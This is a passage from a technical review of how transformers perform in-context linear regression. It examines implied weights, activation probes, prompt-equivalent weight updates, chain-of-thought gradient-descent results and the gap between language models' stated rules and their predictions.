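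### No algorithm, or one tuned to the training data

Hill and colleagues conclude that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalise. On this reading, the network has learned something specific to its training prompts that only resembles regression. It could instead be running an approximate regression algorithm whose constants, such as a step size or a preconditioner, suit only the training data.

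A model can implement an algorithm and still fail outside the training distribution. The linear layer is known to take one preconditioned gradient step, yet it fails when the input distribution changes. It would probably fail the subspace test too, because if the training inputs have no variance in some directions, the loss does not depend on the parameters that act on those directions, and gradient flow leaves them at their starting values.

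A rotation also illustrates this point for the network of Hill and colleagues. Rotating both w and x leaves w·x unchanged, so a fixed rotation that maps the complement onto the training subspace would turn every problem from the complement into one like those in training. Adding this rotation before the first layer would let the network solve these problems without changes to any later layer. The network can evidently do regression in ten dimensions, but only in the coordinates it was trained on, whereas OLS gives the same predictions however the inputs are rotated.

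The errors that Garg and colleagues found under rescaling also fit a tuned algorithm. A step size close to the largest safe value for ordinary inputs is too large for doubled inputs, because S becomes four times as large. For halved inputs, each step removes only about a quarter as much of the remaining error along weak directions. Rescaling the weights would not change the relative error of such an algorithm, and the network was much less sensitive to the weights than to the inputs. The match is imperfect, since tripling the weights raised the network's error about 46-fold, while the error of a method linear in the labels would rise at most ninefold.

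The second reading is therefore better for networks trained on the full space, at least for moderate changes of scale. Its weakness is that its constants can be adjusted to fit almost any failure after the fact, so it is convincing only if it predicts the network's errors in advance.

Halving the inputs would provide such a test. A researcher would first use ordinary contexts of 40 examples to estimate the network's filter, the factor it applies to Xᵀy along each eigenvector of S. The eigenvalues of S in these contexts typically range from about 3 to 117, and halving the inputs changes this range to about 1 to 29. Most of the new eigenvalues therefore fall where the filter is already known, so it should predict the new implied weights there, including their errors, without refitting. If the predictions held, the network would be applying one procedure at both scales. If they failed at eigenvalues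 the network had handled well at the original scale, no fixed filter could describe it.

The network trained on a subspace needs a different test because it may be running regression on garbled inputs. The combined-label test described earlier for conjugate gradient would work here, with inputs from the subspace's complement. Regression with a fixed filter would give the wrong weights for each task, but combining the labels would still combine those weights in the same way. If the weights did not combine this way, the second reading would lose its main support for this network.

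## Weights encoded in activations and weight updates equivalent to a prompt

Implied weights describe a network's behaviour, so they cannot show whether it trains a small model in its activations, as Akyürek and colleagues suggest. Researchers have looked for evidence inside networks, and their work has produced several other objects that also go by the name of weights or weight updates:

| Object | Source | Applies to | Sign of failure |
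|---|---|---|---|
| Implied weights | Predictions on many queries | One context, all queries | Large residuals on fresh queries |
| Decoded weights | Activations, through a trained probe | One context, one layer | Probe does no better than on a control network |
| Prompt-equivalent update | Attention outputs with and without the context | One context, one query | None, because a formula always supplies the update |
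| Output weights | The network's own output | One context | Output far from the true weights |

### Probing for Xᵀy and the OLS weights

An activation probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network's parameters stay frozen. Akyürek and colleagues worked with four-dimensional regression problems and probed for the vector Xᵀy and the OLS weights. They trained a separate probe for each quantity, layer and number of examples.

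Each probe applies a linear map to the activations at every position and averages the results in learned proportions. It then passes the average to either a linear map or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. The proportions are the same for every prompt, so they show where the transformer stores the probed quantity. With up to four examples, the average came mostly from the position of the latest label. With more examples, it came evenly from the positions of the labels after the fourth. The query comes after these positions, so attention could read a weight vector from them.

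Xᵀy became decodable at about layer 7 and the OLS weights at about layer 12. Ridge and OLS multiply Xᵀy by an inverse matrix, so they would produce this order. Gradient descent would too, because its first step is proportional to Xᵀy. A probe for the moment matrix S might have helped to distinguish gradient descent from the other two, but Akyürek and colleagues did not train one.

Xᵀy and the OLS weights are also hard to distinguish in long contexts. With standard Gaussian inputs and at least d noiseless examples, Xᵀy/(n + d + 1) estimates the OLS weights with an expected squared error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) per weight, on a scale where guessing zero gives 1. In four dimensions, the error is 0.11 with 40 examples, so a probe that found only Xᵀy would seem to recover the OLS weights fairly accurately. With ten examples the error is 0.33, so shorter contexts are a better test of whether the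 activations encode the OLS weights.

The two-layer probes were more accurate than the linear ones. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the network encodes both quantities non-linearly, unlike their constructions, which store a weight vector as plain numbers. But a two-layer probe can do part of the calculation itself. With one input coordinate, the OLS weight is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ². If a layer holds the two sums separately, a linear probe cannot divide one by the other, but a two-layer probe can learn to. It would then output a weight that the network had not yet computed.

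As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another network on tasks whose weights were always all ones, so it had nothing to learn from the context. They then gave it ordinary contexts and trained the same kinds of probe on its activations. These probes had much larger errors, so the original result depends on what the network learned to do. The control doesn't show how much of the calculation the original network has completed by a given layer, because a network that can ignore the labels doesn't need to keep even the quantities used to compute the OLS weights.

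The probes also failed on the input layer, which Akyürek and colleagues take as a sign that success deeper in the network is not trivial. The failure is partly due to the probe's design, which averages across positions first. At the input layer, this leaves only weighted sums of the inputs and labels, which do not determine Xᵀy for several examples. The probe's success at layer 7 does show that the earlier layers had combined inputs and labels.

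### Testing whether the network uses a decoded vector

A probe, like a retrained readout, may pick up information that the later layers don't use. Suppose the OLS weight is 0.6 and two activations both hold this number, but the later layers use only the second. A probe could learn to read either one.

An intervention would settle whether the network uses the number that the probe reads. The researcher changes the activation so that the decoded weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7, then runs the remaining layers. If those layers use this activation, the prediction for the query 2 rises from 1.2 to 1.4. A negative result is less informative than a positive one, because the prediction also stays at 1.2 if the network predicts with a stored weight but the probe reads an unused copy of it.

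When the decoded vector has several dimensions, a researcher can measure the effect of editing it by shifting it by δ and extracting the implied weights before and after the change. If the network uses the vector as its weights, the implied weights also shift by δ. An edit that merely disturbs the network would rarely produce this exact shift. The edit has to cover every position that holds a copy of the vector, because later layers could otherwise attend to an unedited copy.

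For a linear probe that computes Ph from an activation h, the smallest edit to h that changes the output by δ is P⁺δ, where P⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P. A two-layer probe has no such formula, and a numerical search might find an edit that changes the probe's output but has no meaningful effect on the later layers. This is a practical obstacle because the two-layer probes were the accurate ones. Akyürek and colleagues report only decoding, and they call this evidence preliminary.

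A weaker test, without editing activations, is to compare the decoded vector with the network's implied weights where the network predicts badly, for example when all inputs are doubled. The probes learned to predict the OLS weights, which differ from the implied weights in these cases. If the decoded vector matched the implied weights, it would be a better candidate for what the network uses. Matching the OLS weights instead would be evidence against this. The probe may be unreliable on such unfamiliar activations, so this test cannot replace an intervention.

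### A prompt as a change to the parameters

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that changing the parameters of the feed-forward network can reproduce the effect of a context exactly.

Let a be the attention output at the query's position when the prompt holds only the query, and let a_D be the output when the context D comes first. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the context, the changed matrix must satisfy

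(W + ΔW)a = Wa_D

One solution is

ΔW = W(a_D − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_D − a), and adding Wa gives Wa_D. Every later step of the feed-forward network then receives the same numbers as before. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let the context change the attention output from a = (2, 0) to a_D = (2, 1). Then W(a_D − a) is (2, 1), and ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). W + ΔW has rows (2, 2) and (0.5, 1) and maps a to (4, 1), which equals Wa_D.

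The update depends on the query, although Dherin and colleagues write it as a function of the context alone. Suppose that for another query the same context changes the attention output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The updated matrix should then map (0, 1) to W(1, 1) = (3, 1). But the matrix updated for the first query maps it to (2, 1), as W does, because (0, 1) is perpendicular to the first query's a.

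Standard transformer layers also add the attention output directly to their result. For these, Dherin and colleagues need a second correction, which adds a_D − a to the feed-forward network's final constant term. Their main theorem also covers updates that replace only part of the context and leave the rest in the prompt.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position, every layer and the usual placement of layer normalisation. If f is the vector that enters the feed-forward network without the context and g is the vector that enters it with the context, the update is

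ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖²

with a separate g and a separate update for each position. Changing the layers in turn lets the whole network process the query alone, since each changed layer passes on the vector it would have produced with the context present.

### Why the identity cannot identify an algorithm

The formula requires only that f is not zero, so it holds for untrained parameters, for contexts with shuffled labels, and for networks that average the nearest labels instead of doing regression. Dherin and colleagues point out that it also holds when a recurrent network replaces attention. Since every candidate algorithm has such an update, finding one is not evidence for any particular algorithm over the others.

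Their experiment confirms the algebra. They trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression and computed its loss both with the context and with the updated matrix in place of the context. The two losses agreed at every checkpoint during training, and they would agree just as closely if the network had learned nothing. Innocenti and Achour found the same agreement for a five-layer transformer.

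If a network predicts p for the query x, a similar formula, px/‖x‖², always gives a weight vector that reproduces that prediction. The ridge network in the earlier two-dimensional example predicts 2.2 for (1, 1), so this vector is (1.1, 1.1). But for the query (1, 0), the vector gives 1.1, while the network predicts 1.4. Implied weights are informative because one vector has to fit the predictions for more than d queries.

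The update also does not have to be low-rank. In the example above, the requirement ΔWa = (2, 1) fixes only the first column of ΔW. The formula sets the second column to zero, which makes the change as small as possible, much as minimum-norm OLS gives the smallest weights that fit the context.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as a form of gradient descent. Adding the context tokens one at a time gives a sequence of matrices, and they write each change as a gradient step on a loss that is linear in W. However, they define each loss from the change it is meant to explain, so any sequence fits this description. For example, a number w that moves from 0 to 5 and then to 3 takes two gradient steps of size 1, on the losses −5w and 2w, neither of which measures error in predicting the labels.

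They also found that the changes shrink as the context grows, and that the test loss falls much as it does when stochastic gradient descent trains W on the same examples. The changes would shrink for any estimate that converges, and similar losses do not show that the two procedures reach similar matrices.

Dherin and colleagues defend their result by noting that earlier links between in-context learning and weight updates relied on linear attention and regression prompts, while theirs does not. They suggest that in-context learning depends less on the details of attention than on ordinary networks' ability to turn changes in their input into changes in their parameters. This is a reasonable view of what the architecture permits, but the result is too general to provide any information about the algorithm a model uses.

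### One update for many queries

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turn the identity into something that can fail. The exact update must be recomputed for every token, so they look for one matrix M that works for all of them. For each token i, let aᵢ be the attention output without the instruction and δᵢ the change that the instruction causes. They minimise Σ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖², which gives

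M = (ΣWδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is the least-squares formula for implied weights, with attention outputs as the test inputs and vectors in place of the predictions. The residuals now measure how well a single parameter change can replace the prompt.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They repeated the fit layer by layer and also added the average of the δᵢ as a constant. Without the instruction, the changed model added and multiplied short lists of numbers perfectly, as the original did with the instruction. It translated 93 per cent of French words and named 48 per cent of capitals correctly, compared with 97 and 79 per cent for the original with the instruction.

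They also stored invented dictionary entries in the model. With 32 entries, it answered 91 per cent of questions correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when questions were worded differently from those used in the fit. Implied weights have the same weakness when predictions are non-linear.

### Networks that output their weights

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* studies a single layer of linear attention that outputs its implied weights. The layer receives an extra token with a slot for these weights, initially set to zero. With chain of thought, the layer writes an estimate of the weights, adds it to the prompt and runs again.

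If the layer runs only once, its best possible output is again a single gradient step, Xᵀy/(n + d + 1). For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the expected squared error of this estimate is 0.34 per weight. Repeated runs let the layer take further steps, and the paper proves that training leads to this solution from a suitable starting point. But the training sequences list the estimates of gradient descent, and the loss rewards the layer for continuing the list. The proof therefore shows that the layer can learn an algorithm from demonstrations, but not which algorithm it would learn without them.

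The paper also proves that the trained layer works on inputs with other covariances, provided the eigenvalues lie safely between 0 and 2/η. Gradient descent with step size η converges in this range, so here a researcher can use the algorithm to predict where the network will stop working. If η = 0.5, the upper limit is 4, and doubling standard Gaussian inputs raises their covariance eigenvalues from 1 to 4.

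*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* removes the demonstrations after a first stage of training. In the second stage, the loss compares each of the layer's own estimates with the true weights. The layer then moves from gradient descent to the heavy-ball method described earlier, although no training sequence contained it.

The change would not be visible in very long contexts, because the two methods converge at the same rate when S/n is close to the identity matrix. The paper therefore lets n grow only in proportion to d. Its guarantee applies only to very large problems, since a relative error of ε requires n and d to be at least on the order of exp(log⁴(1/ε)). For ε = 0.1 this is about 10¹², ignoring constant factors. However, a simulation in the paper also shows the acceleration.

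A network's architecture can also make it compute something different from the demonstrations it was trained on. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, a softmax layer trained on single steps of ordinary gradient descent learns to take normalised steps instead. With labels of +1 and −1 and zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the classification loss is Σexp(−w·zᵢ), and its gradient is −Σexp(−w·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing the gradient by the loss turns the exponentials into proportions that add up to 1, which is what softmax computes.

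### Reading a closed-form solution from a small network

With a small enough network, researchers can compare the internal calculation with a formula. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, studies regression with one input coordinate and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. Attention can compute the averages, V and C, because they need only sums and products. Layer normalisation does the division by V, as in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*.

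The construction has two layers of linear attention and four numbers at each position. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second produces a vector of the form (V, c, −c, −V), where c is very small and proportional to C(u − x̄). Layer normalisation divides this vector by its standard deviation, which is almost exactly V/√2, so c becomes √2·c/V. With c = 0.01, this is about 0.0071 for V = 2 and 0.0035 for V = 4. The readout scales the result back up. A mask keeps the query out of the averages, so the construction does not need the long contexts that Hagiwara's earlier paper assumed.

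Hagiwara trained ten such networks on contexts of 50 noisy examples, with the least-squares prediction as the target. If a network divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation step should correlate with 1/V across prompts. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the rest. Runs with higher correlations were not always more accurate. The test error was 0.000095 in a run with a correlation of 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.000109 in the run with a correlation of 0.99. Networks that make nearly the same predictions may therefore differ internally.

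Hagiwara examined the most accurate run in detail. It had a correlation of 0.97, and regressing its output on ten candidate terms gave coefficients close to 1, 1 and −1 for the three terms of the formula and close to zero for the others. This confirms which estimator the network computes. Inside the network, the contributions from different positions contained large unwanted terms that cancelled in the sum. Hagiwara attributes these terms to the fact that many parameter settings give the same output. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the proposed mechanism harder to refute.

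Accuracy alone does not rule out gradient descent either. With the best step size that Hagiwara tried, four steps gave an error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the network. The two accounts differ when V is far from 1, its approximate usual value. Four steps with a step size suited to V = 1 leave (1 − V)⁴ of the slope unrecovered, or 2.6 per cent when V is 0.6. For a slope of 1 and a query one unit from the mean, the prediction would be off by 0.026, more than three times the network's typical error of 0.008. Contexts with such a low variance occasionally occur in training, so this difference could be tested without unfamiliar inputs.

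### Correct predictions without a correct rule

Language models can state a rule in words, so researchers can compare the stated rule with the models' predictions. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule, such as a rule that requires one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. They then asked for either the label of a new input or the rule itself. They checked that the examples allowed only one rule within the class they considered, so missing information could not explain a wrong answer.

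The models often predicted labels accurately but failed to state the rule. Their stated rules tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels of the relevant ones. Giving them both the relevant attributes and the permitted levels helped considerably, but adding one plausible extra level could undo much of the gain. Training a model on stating rules and predicting labels together improved the stated rules without harming the predictions. The four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

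Part of the gap between prediction accuracy and stated-rule accuracy comes from the scoring. A stated rule counted as correct only if it agreed with the true one on every input tested from the full range, whereas prediction accuracy was measured on 32 queries per rule and condition. A model whose predictions followed a slightly wrong rule that errs on 2 per cent of such queries would still answer all 32 correctly about half the time.

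To apply the idea behind implied weights, a researcher could record a model's label for every possible input, find the rule that best reproduces those labels, and compare it with the model's stated rule. A difference between the two would mean that the stated rule misdescribes the one behind the model's predictions. If they agreed but were both wrong, the model would have learned the wrong rule from the examples.
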